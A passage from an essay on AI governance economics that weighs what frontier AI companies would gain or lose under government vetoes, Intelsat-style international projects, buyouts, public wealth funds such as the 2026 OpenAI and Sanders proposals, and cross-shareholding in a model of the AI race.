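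The improvement depends on the government judging releases independently of the company, and there are some reasons to doubt that it would under OGI. Regulators would rely on the company for much of their information. If officials and their donors own shares, they lose money when a release is blocked, just as the company does. In the extreme case, the government always agrees with the company and the second veto adds nothing. Under OGI-N, a company's own veto is also less effective, since a competitor can release a similar system a few months later.

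The dual veto is a fair argument that OGI could be safer than a national project, but it doesn't answer the objection about support, because it assumes that the government has a veto and is willing to use it. A veto that regulators use often is the kind of costly rule that incumbents might resist. A golden share, which gives its holder the right to block certain decisions, could make the veto firm. Bostrom mentions this in a footnote, but counts a government-held golden share as a form of soft nationalisation that takes the model further from OGI.

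The company's own veto may make OGI slightly more acceptable. It gives founders and researchers who care about how people use the technology a right to refuse, which a national project can't offer. Anthropic used that right when it turned down the Pentagon's terms, and some leaders and staff might tolerate a real government veto in exchange for a secure veto of their own. But they would want assurance that refusing won't bring the kind of retaliation that Anthropic is still fighting in court.

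## What would a national or international AI project offer the existing companies?

Governments could also build AGI themselves, alone or together, instead of regulating the companies that build it. The companies would then lose their most valuable business, or at least control of it. The kind of project would determine what their leaders, staff and investors got in return. Most proposals draw on one of three precedents.

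A national project would follow the model of the Manhattan Project. The US government paid for it, owned the factories and decided how to use the bomb, but hired companies to do much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran plutonium reactors for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. An AI version might take over the companies' chips, models and researchers, or hire the companies as contractors. Either way, officials would make the big decisions, and investors would get whatever price or fee the government agreed to.

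CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a jointly run project. Its member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, each has one vote on its council, and nobody owns shares in it. A "CERN for AI" would therefore have little to offer investors beyond contracts to supply chips and data centres. If private companies could keep developing frontier AI, the laboratory would compete with them for researchers and computing power. If governments banned private frontier development to protect the laboratory's lead, investors would lose that business, and staff who moved to the laboratory would earn a salary but no stock.

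The third precedent is Intelsat, a consortium of states that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members invested, voted roughly in proportion to their stakes and earned a return. The American member was a private company with its own shareholders, so Intelsat is the most useful precedent for what existing AI companies might accept.

### How Intelsat divided votes and profits

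President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite system in May 1961. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962, and two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how Intelsat worked.

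Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, so American calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the US share. Forethought gives that share as 60.1%, but Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, cites a State Department announcement that puts it at 61%. The higher figure is probably right. Later members could take at most 17% of the votes, with every founder giving up the same proportion, so the US share could never fall below

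61% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

This matches the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports, whereas a start at 60.1% would have let the share drop just below half.

The United States could therefore block any decision, but it needed other members' support for some. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans couldn't block a launch forever. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

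Members paid for the satellites and for using them. In return they got the service, a return on their capital, free access to the inventions and technical data, and the right to own ground stations. Companies from each member country could also win contracts in proportion to that country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. This condition favoured American firms, which had a large technological lead.

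The United States got early control by promising to renegotiate later. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, its share of the votes could not exceed 40% however much it used the system, and it lost management of the network by 1979. The Americans expected this and thought it a good trade, because the most important technical choices were made early.

The Soviet Union proposed a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1968 and set it up in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, partly because members liked the terms and partly because the US government controlled the only Western rockets that could launch such satellites. From 1965, it refused to launch any that competed with Intelsat. The Soviet Union also had little commercial reason to compete, since most of its long-distance traffic was domestic.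 National, regional and fibre-optic competitors gradually weakened the monopoly, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

### Did shares in Comsat win over the telephone companies?

AT&T, the incumbent, carried nearly all overseas telephone calls from the United States, and in 1960 it told regulators that it planned its own satellite system. Officials didn't want an AT&T monopoly, partly because it would probably have served only rich countries. Some senators wanted the government to own the satellites. Congress compromised in 1962 by creating Comsat, a private company partly owned by telephone and telegraph companies. Comsat would represent the United States in Intelsat and manage the network.

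Comsat sold 10 million shares at $20 each in June 1964. According to Comsat's tenth-anniversary history, 163 communications companies bought half and more than 130,000 public shareholders bought the rest. Levin, citing the prospectus, lists the largest holdings as 29% for AT&T, 10.5% for ITT, 3.5% for General Telephone and 2.5% for RCA. AT&T therefore paid about $58 million for about 2.9 million shares. The anniversary history gives the same holding for AT&T at the end of 1972, and a director from AT&T's side told the COMSAT History Project from memory that the company had put in somewhat over $50 million.

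The public shareholders elected six of Comsat's fifteen directors, the communications companies elected six, and the President appointed three. No single company could elect more than three directors, so AT&T could fill at most a fifth of the board seats.

AT&T supported a joint venture from early on, though at first it wanted only international communications companies to be able to join. Levin thinks the company was trying to avoid a straight choice between an AT&T monopoly and government ownership. If so, it accepted Comsat partly for the shares and partly because the alternative might have been worse.

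Levin was already worried that the new owners would hold satellites back to protect their undersea cables. AT&T and the British Post Office planned to spend about $363 million on new cables between 1963 and 1965, more than six times what AT&T paid for its Comsat shares. For every dollar of profit that moved from AT&T's cables to Comsat, AT&T would get back at most 29 cents as a shareholder. AT&T would gain overall only if a satellite earned more than about 3.4 times the profit of the cable business it displaced.

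AT&T's later behaviour fits this calculation. In the autumn of 1967 it proposed a fifth transatlantic cable. Comsat objected that the cable would take traffic from its satellites and raise the cost of each remaining circuit. According to Ende's *International Telecommunications*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed the cable in 1968 but required AT&T and its partners to fill cable and satellites at about the same rate and to cut telephone charges by at least 25%. Ende worked for the FCC, so this account may flatter the regulator, but the FCC would hardly have needed to order AT&T to use satellites if its Comsat shares had already given it enough reason to.

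The communications companies also won half of the American ground stations, which the FCC had first awarded to Comsat alone. In 1966 the FCC barred Comsat from selling directly to most final customers, mainly to protect the telegraph companies. In later interviews for the COMSAT History Project, Ted Westfall, who represented ITT on Comsat's board, said there was "no question" that the companies' directors had a conflict of interest, and Comsat's president, Joseph Charyk, recalled that those directors stayed out of discussions about how Comsat should enter the domestic market.

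Still, the communications companies' part-ownership did fairly little to hold Comsat back. Comsat's first satellite went up in April 1965, and Intelsat covered the globe by 1969. Comsat used satellites in high, stationary orbits, although AT&T had preferred lower ones, but it ordered the first of these in April 1964, two months before the companies bought any shares and five months before they elected directors. AT&T's power came mainly from being Comsat's biggest customer, which it would have been without owning any shares. There was also a good case for some cables, since one of AT&T's new ones helped to carry the traffic when a satellite failed in June 1969.

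Most of the communications companies didn't keep their shares for long. ITT sold 716,250 shares in 1968, and by the end of that year the companies' combined stake had fallen from 50% to about 38%, according to Comsat (1969). In 1972 the FCC required AT&T to sell its Comsat stock as a condition of approving a satellite deal between the two companies, COMSAT News (1973) reported. It also required that any directors AT&T nominated have no ties to AT&T. The shares probably made it easier to get the companies' consent. But AT&T still favored the old technology, because it owned far more of that than of the new one.

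### Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's 2025 report argues that Intelsat shows a joint project can build a commercially and strategically important technology while leaving the United States mostly in charge. It doesn't argue that such a project would be desirable for AGI. It also lists differences between the two cases, including that the US government had developed much of the early satellite technology, while private companies have developed the leading AI systems and own almost all the chips. This difference matters a lot for incumbents because no company had a large satellite business to give up when Congress created Comsat.

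The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the report, set out a more detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026). The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He picked the last four because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. The United States would receive 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

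Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies and individuals would have no vote. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the equity, could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies and other private investors bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. It could then meet the two-thirds voting requirement alone, unless the rules counted non-voting shares in the total. Only the requirement for six of the nine founders to agree would stop it from making major decisions alone, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

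Member countries would stop frontier training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, a company could still train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations if the project approved and inspectors checked that the model couldn't automate much of AI research. That exception would help a company that wants a better chatbot, but it wouldn't help Anthropic much if, as Mowshowitz thinks, using AI to build better AI is the core of its business plan.

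The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. The project would own the resulting models, though it could give a private company the right to sell them through a major decision. Companies could also invest in the project. MacAskill includes companies partly to make the plan more acceptable to the private sector.

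This is a reasonable offer to a company that wins the contract and has cash to invest. Governments would choose the winner, since that is one of the major decisions, but MacAskill doesn't explain what the other companies would get. He proposes no buyout and no exchange of existing shares for shares in the project. He expects top researchers to be more willing to join an international project than a purely American one, but he doesn't discuss what would happen to the stock they already own. An Anthropic employee with $44 million in stock might ask about that first.

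### Buying out, converting or hiring the companies

A buyout is the simplest way to compensate the existing companies. The government would buy all the shares from investors and staff for cash, and the leaders would either work for the project or leave. At recent valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $2.35 trillion, roughly a third of what the US government spends in a year. Google DeepMind has no share price, so Alphabet and the government would have to negotiate one. Cash would also make researchers rich enough to retire just when the project needed them, unless the government paid them gradually.

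Governments could avoid most of the cash cost by converting company shares into project shares. Owners of rival companies would then all profit from the same project and have less reason to race each other or undermine the project. A full conversion would leave them with no competing business to protect, unlike AT&T, which kept its cables while it owned shares in Comsat.

The difficulty is the rate at which owners would exchange their company shares for shares in the project. Suppose the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI received the entire 23% that MacAskill's design reserves for later investors. The project would have to be worth $2.35 trillion / 0.23, or $10.2 trillion, for them to break even. A monopoly on AGI might be worth that much, since it wouldn't lose profits to competitors. But governments would also want the project to go slowly, limit dangerous uses and share its benefits, all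 of which would lower the value of the shares. And none of the 23% would be left for the owners of the other three companies, or to sell for cash.

Founders would still lose their votes in a conversion on MacAskill's terms. Contracting would let founders keep their companies and staff keep their shares, but fees are a poor substitute for owning the technology. If investors want a 10% return and expect no growth, a company worth $1.1 trillion needs to earn $110 billion a year. A contractor paid its costs plus 10% would need $1.1 trillion of work every year to earn that much. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one such contract a year would almost support one company at its present value, though not if it were paid on DuPont's terms.

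### Why the price depends on the alternative

Owners deciding whether to sell will compare the offer with what they expect if they refuse. Suppose a company's shares are worth V if the government leaves it alone, R if the government bans frontier training outside the project, and C if it seizes the company and pays compensation. If owners put the chance of a ban at r and of seizure at s, the lowest price they will accept is

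P = (1 − r − s) × V + r × R + s × C

Let V be 100 and R be 40, because the company could still sell its existing models after a ban. The last column applies the same percentages to a company worth $1.1 trillion if left alone.

| What the owners expect if they refuse | Lowest price | For a $1.1 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| The government does nothing | 100 | $1.1 trillion |
| 50% chance of a ban | 70 | $770 billion |
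| 50% chance of a ban, 10% chance of seizure without compensation | 60 | $660 billion |
| 50% chance of a ban, 10% chance of seizure at full value | 70 | $770 billion |

In this example, a credible threat to regulate saves the government $330 billion. A threat to seize the company at full value saves nothing more, and American owners can expect courts to require compensation. The US government can often regulate a business without paying for the resulting losses, so a ban is the more useful threat. But owners might argue in court that a ban went so far that it amounted to seizure.

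The threat has to be credible before negotiations start. A government that had already promised not to nationalise the companies or regulate them harshly, as open global investment partly requires, would have to pay close to 100. A government that spent years threatening them could pay less, but meanwhile it would frighten investors away from companies it still depended on. A low price might also fail to persuade the people who control the votes. If founders valued control at another 35 on this scale, an offer of 70 would satisfy investors but not the founders, and the government would have to raise its offer or force the sale.

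### Is a project worth the companies' opposition?

The existing companies would probably dislike all three kinds of project, except perhaps a generous buyout or a conversion. Their dislike isn't a decisive objection. MacAskill's main argument for a project is that it could have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, and so could slow down when the work became dangerous. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

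A company in a close race can't do this by itself. If it is two months ahead and pauses for six, it ends up four months behind. Its rivals can't easily promise to wait, because each would gain by breaking the promise and competition law may forbid the agreement. This may be why Anthropic's plan for slower development depends heavily on the rest of the industry. A project that merged the leading companies would remove this problem among them.

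The cost to shareholders also looks small compared with the possible benefit. A one-year halt would cost them about 9% of their company's value, or $100 billion for Anthropic's owners. If the halt made a catastrophe that killed everyone in the United States just 0.1 percentage points less likely, it would save 340,000 lives in expectation. US regulators value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so the benefit would be about $4.4 trillion, without counting anyone abroad. Even if the government compensated every frontier company in full, the benefit would far exceed the cost. The calculation only works if people use the extra year to make AI safer, which a halt makes possible but doesn't guarantee.

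A monopoly also has to include the competitors that matter. China could join MacAskill's project, but not as a founder, and it might well refuse. He would bar countries from AI-related trade if they kept training frontier models, and he hopes that larger training runs would put the project far enough ahead to slow down later. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. If China kept up, the project would have sped up the race without gaining time to pause. Intelsat could rely on its control of rockets, and the nearest equivalent for AI is control of advanced chips. That control depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

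Even if the monopoly holds, a single project concentrates power, and one run by many governments may make slow or bad decisions. MacAskill himself has become less sure. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his design, he writes that he now expects AI to speed up its own development less dramatically and thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both changes weaken the case for overriding the companies.

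Opposition could also use up the time a project is meant to gain. Intelsat's negotiators needed two years after Congress passed the law, even with weak partners and only one powerful incumbent. Five rich companies could spend longer in court and in Congress while still training larger models. Staff would be the harder problem, because a government that forces a company to sell its shares still can't make researchers work well for the new owner. Paying researchers generously for their stock, with much of the money due only after several years on the project, might be cheaper than losing them.

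## What would companies gain or lose if the public owned part of them?

A government can also take a stake in each company and leave the rest with its current owners. The shares would usually go into a public wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds them on behalf of citizens and pays out some of the returns. OpenAI, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders all backed some form of public ownership in 2026, but Sanders wanted 50% of each company and OpenAI discussed giving 5%.

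### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI described its fund in a policy paper in April. Gardels writes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open who would put money into it. The company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the paper.

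Gardels recalls that Altman has elsewhere proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, paid in shares. If the fund never sold any, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and about half after 27.

On July 2, the *Financial Times* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. The government would pay no cash and hold the shares through a new public fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $6 annually from OpenAI's shares.

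A month earlier, on June 5, President Trump had said publicly that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). His administration already had stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for the AI stakes. The White House didn't say how much it wanted or how it would use the shares. Fortune (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new federal savings scheme for children.

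Sanders introduced his bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in the U.S. Senate on June 18. It would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales, including chipmakers and data centre owners. The company would pay once, by issuing enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50% of every share class. If it later issued shares to anyone else, including its staff, it would have to issue an equal number to the Treasury.

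| Proposal | Who pays | Votes | Who gets the money | Safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wealth fund | Left open | Not specified | Citizens | None attached to the fund |
| The 5% offer | Shareholders of each leading company | Not reported | Residents, as a dividend | None reported |
| Trump's remarks | Not specified | Not specified | The public, perhaps through a fund or children's accounts | None |
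| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of large AI companies | Half of every class, plus board seats | Everyone in the US, through payments and public services | Public safety is one of the fund's five goals |

The administration's Intel deal gives some idea of what a negotiated stake might look like. The government got about 10% of the company in August 2025, took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A similar stake in OpenAI would leave its leaders in charge.

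### What the Sanders bill would do to control

Founders would probably mind losing votes under Sanders's bill as much as losing money. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, so special voting shares would give founders no protection. Anthropic's founders would presumably see their share of the general vote fall from 50.1% to about 25%. The public's half would be enough to block a proposal that needed a majority, but not to pass one without help from another shareholder.

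A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the shares allowed. The President would choose the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with Senate approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. The members would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Directors could not be sued for putting those goals ahead of profit. This is the only one of the proposals that would give someone inside the company both a duty to care about safety and the power to act on it.

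However, the bill would forbid the commission to vote its shares in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct, which would probably include a joint pause in training. The commission could press each company separately to slow down, but a company is most willing to do so when its rivals do too. In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders says Americans must have the ability to slow AI down. Congress would need to add a safety exception to the bill to give them that ability.

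The bill would give companies with other businesses 90 days to split off their AI work. Read literally, it would also bar any firm in another line of business from owning part of an AI company, so Amazon and Google would have to sell their shares in Anthropic.

Staff would lose about half the value of their stock. If Anthropic's share price fell from $85 to $42.50, an option to buy a share at $2.91 would lose 52% of its value. Paying new researchers in shares would also become more expensive for the other owners, because the company would have to give the Treasury a share for each one it gave a researcher.

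Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. That implies the taxed businesses are worth $14 trillion, about six times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI together, so most of the money would come from other firms. The payout would be 5% of the fund's value, or $350 billion a year. If the fund didn't sell shares, it would need that much in dividends, and the companies would have to pay private shareholders the same amount. Anthropic and OpenAI currently pay no dividends.

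American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, so even a $350 billion payout would replace only about 3% of their wages.

### Where the companies and the government stand

Sanders's bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. OpenAI proposed one, but the 5% stake it offered is a tenth of what Sanders wants. In 2025, Anthropic suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI as one idea to consider if AI displaced workers quickly. Musk called for the federal government to send people generous cheques, which isn't a proposal to give up shares.

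Anthropic's position on a government stake is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the company has argued for universal capital accounts, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. But Tech Times described it in June as sitting out Trump's plan, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that it hadn't discussed a stake with the White House by early July. It therefore seems to support broad ownership in principle but hasn't offered any of its own shares. On Google, Meta and the other companies, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) says only that rivals' support was unclear.

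By early December 2026, the government had not announced a stake in any of the five companies. Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced his bill, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The 5% plan would probably need an act of Congress too. In October, Trump was still saying only that he might take stakes.

Some owners have offered gifts. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Bessent said one of the company's founders would soon make a large donation to Trump Accounts, but he gave no name or amount (EconoTimes, *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation*, 2026). Five days later, SpaceX pledged one share to every active account, and Musk promised to match it (Sinkewicz, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*, 2026). The accounts held more than $9 billion by December 1 (The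 White House, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*, 2026). That $9 billion is about a fifth of what 5% of OpenAI was worth in March.

These gifts spread ownership a little, mostly among American children, but do almost nothing for safety. They give the government no votes or information and place no duties on the donors. They may win the donors some goodwill, and the donors decide how much to give.

### When would owners gain by giving shares away?

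Suppose owners give away a fraction f of a company that would be worth V₀ without the gift and V₁ with it. They gain if

(1 − f) × V₁ > V₀

The gift therefore has to raise the company's value by more than f / (1 − f), which is 5.3% for a 5% gift and 100% for a 50% gift. At the March valuation, OpenAI's owners would have given up $42.6 billion in a 5% gift, and would have come out ahead if it added more than $44.8 billion to the value of the whole company.

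A gift might add that much by preventing a delay. At a 10% discount rate, postponing all of a company's profits by six and a half months costs 5% of its value. A 5% gift would therefore pay for itself if it spared OpenAI a delay longer than that, but a 50% gift would have to prevent a delay of more than seven years.

Partial public ownership might also reduce the risk of confiscation. Suppose owners see a 10% chance of confiscation, as in the worked example. If they gave away 5% of the company, that chance would have to fall to about 5.3% for them to break even. If they gave away 50%, they would keep at most half the company's value, so they would agree only if they thought confiscation was otherwise more likely than not.

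The Sanders bill could make the 5% offer look cheap to owners. If they see a 10% chance that a future Congress will take half the company, they already expect to lose 5% of its value, so they would break even by giving away 5% if that removed the risk. But the gift might instead lead to further demands, because a later Congress could find it easier to demand 10% or 20% once a fund exists and voters receive money from it.

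Sanders's bill is a tax, so the owners don't have to agree to it. They could still fight it in court, lobby against it or move their businesses abroad. The bill would count a company that moved as American if the same shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers mainly stayed in the United States. That might stop existing companies from moving only on paper, but it wouldn't stop founders from starting new ones abroad. Policy analysts who spoke to The Center Square, an American news service, also warned of offshoring.

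How a gift of shares to the public affects safety depends heavily on what the owners get in return. Owners might be willing to give up 5% to avert a punitive tax, which would cost the public money but wouldn't make AI more dangerous. They might also give up 5% to avert a safety test or a delayed release, in which case they would get richer by weakening the safety regime.

The timing of OpenAI's offer is suggestive but doesn't show which of these it wanted. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* notes that the news came days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The White House had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. But OpenAI first suggested a stake more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*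 (2026), so the delay can't have been the original reason. The *Financial Times* described the aim as clearing political obstacles. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration.

Leaders may like the idea more than investors do. A 5% stake without votes takes no control away from a chief executive, and better relations with the White House make the job easier. Investors bear most of the cost because they own most of the shares.

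Each company would also prefer that only its rivals gave shares to the public. Suppose public goodwill raises the value of every AI company by 6%, regardless of which ones give. The owners of a company that gives away 5% of its shares end up only 0.7% better off, while the owners of one that gives nothing gain the full 6%. It therefore makes sense for Altman to insist that every leading developer contribute, and a law that binds them all makes sense for the same reason. If only OpenAI gave shares and got favourable treatment, competition could suffer. David Sherman, a strategist at the computing network io.net, warned Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval" and hurt competition.

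### Would a part-owner regulate better?

Supporters of public stakes think ownership could make the state a better overseer. Directors see documents and hear arguments that never reach a regulator, and votes let the state act before a dangerous release instead of fining the company afterward. Ownership might also make AI more acceptable to the public. Trump has argued that Americans will like AI better if they benefit from it. American Action Forum, a free-market think tank that opposes the Sanders bill, acknowledges a growing view in both parties that government involvement could encourage more responsible management.

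A state also bears far more of the harm from an accident than private owners do. If it owned half the company in the worked example, it would lose 1.5 by insisting on the safety test but prevent an expected harm of 50, so it would have a strong reason to insist.

This assumes that officials weigh the whole harm, but they have political reasons to give the share price too much weight. A falling price is immediate and visible, while nobody can point to the accident that a test prevented. Axios similarly notes that a government with 5% of OpenAI would have "a vested interest" when deciding whether to limit a model's release. Under Sanders's plan, a rule that cut the value of AI companies by 8% would cost the fund $560 billion and each American about $80 a year, and opponents of the rule would cite those losses.

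The government already has a financial interest in these companies because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. If a company pays that rate in full, a 5% stake raises the government's total claim on its profits from 21% to about 25%, and a 50% stake raises it to about 60%. By this measure, OpenAI's offer would change the government's incentives only slightly, while Sanders's bill would change them a lot.

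The comparison understates the effect of a small stake because share values respond sooner than tax receipts. A company that makes no profit pays little tax, so the Treasury loses little today if a rule reduces the company's future profits. A fund that values its shares every month would soon record a loss. President Trump would also find it easier to boast about a rising stake than about future tax receipts. Axios reported in July that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government bought a stake.

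### How governments treat what they own

The best direct evidence comes from US pollution and drinking-water law, which applies the same rules to public and private facilities. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how often each kind of owner broke the rules and how regulators responded, using statistical controls for other differences. They studied more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and over 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

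Publicly owned power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to be out of compliance and 20% more likely to have committed a high-priority violation. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and were 29% more likely to break monitoring rules. Regulators were also more lenient with public violators. They were 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital, although only 1% less likely to impose any punitive sanction. They were 3% less likely to take formal enforcement action against a public water utility.

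Konisky and Teodoro think public managers find compliance harder because they may need voters or politicians to approve higher prices or taxes to pay for it. They can also appeal to political allies when a regulator objects, and fines deter them less because the public pays. The study is observational, so public facilities may differ from private ones in ways the controls missed, but the pattern appears under two laws.

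The evidence from public facilities applies only partly to a minority stake. Most of those facilities had no private shareholders, while a company that gave away 5% would still have owners who want profits and want to avoid fines. The government would also still have a financial reason to fine the company. If a government owns a fraction a of a company and fines it F, it receives F but loses a × F as a shareholder, for a net gain of (1 − a) × F. It therefore keeps 95 cents of each dollar in fines if it owns 5% of the company, 50 cents if it owns 50%, and nothing if it owns the whole company.

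The AI case could be worse in another respect. Local governments owned most of the water utilities, and state or federal agencies enforced the law. If the federal government held a stake in OpenAI, it would be part-owner, regulator and customer at once.

Volkswagen is a closer precedent for minority ownership. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board. Volkswagen nevertheless sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests, until American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. The board seats apparently didn't give the state the information that mattered, which is a reason to doubt that a few public directors would learn what an AI company wanted to hide. But the state's stake didn't prevent punishment. Prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018, and the state received the money. The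 state owned about 12% of the equity, so the fine cost it only about €120 million as a shareholder.

France owned nearly 20% of Renault when it investigated diesel emissions in 2016. Three members of the official inquiry told the *Financial Times* that its published report left out damaging details about how Renault's cars behaved during tests. The government denied hiding anything, and its consumer-fraud agency sent the Renault case to prosecutors that November. Different parts of the state may therefore have treated Renault differently. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but the French one suggests that even a minority stake can make a regulator's findings hard to trust.

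A government can reduce the conflict by keeping ownership separate from safety oversight. Norway owns 67% of the oil company Equinor but leaves safety inspections to a separate agency, which regularly orders Equinor to fix problems. The Sanders bill would partly separate the two. Commissioners couldn't own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving, and the President could remove them only for cause, although the Supreme Court has weakened such protections at other agencies.

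A fund could also sell its AI shares and buy a broad mix of other investments, much as Alaska does with its oil money. Its payouts would then depend less on the companies the government regulates, but it would lose its votes in them. OpenAI's April paper leans towards this kind of fund, while Sanders wants to keep the shares for the control they give.

If the government mainly wants control over dangerous releases, it doesn't need a claim on profits. In 2025 the Trump administration took a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some decisions but gives it no part of the earnings. A similar share in an AI company would give the government power over releases without giving it a reason to protect the stock price. The share would cost investors little unless the government used its veto, but founders who care about control might well prefer to give up 5% of the profits.

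## Would sharing profits between rivals make them more careful?

A company that gets nothing if a rival builds AGI first has a reason to hurry, even when hurrying is dangerous. If it owned part of the rival, it would lose less money if the rival won, so being careful would be less of a financial risk. Rivals could arrange this by owning shares in each other, which is called cross-shareholding. They could also sign a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits.

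### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

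A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The capability range μ determines how much skill matters compared with taking safety risks. When μ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by taking risks.

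Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. One of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens at

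s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if this is larger than 1

With two teams, each chooses a safety level of μ/(2e). If μ and e are both 1, that level is 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if neither had cut corners. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2.

Safety can be lower when teams know who is ahead. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, because a close rival forces it to cut corners to stay ahead. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, safety then averages only 0.33.

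### What if rivals owned part of each other?

Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity, for instance by building trust or merging projects, but don't discuss shares. The rest of this calculation applies their model.

Suppose the owners of two equally valuable companies swap a fraction k of their shares. Each group now owns 1 − k of its original company and k of the other. A rival's win is therefore worth k/(1 − k) as much to them as their own company's win, so

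e = 1 − k/(1 − k)

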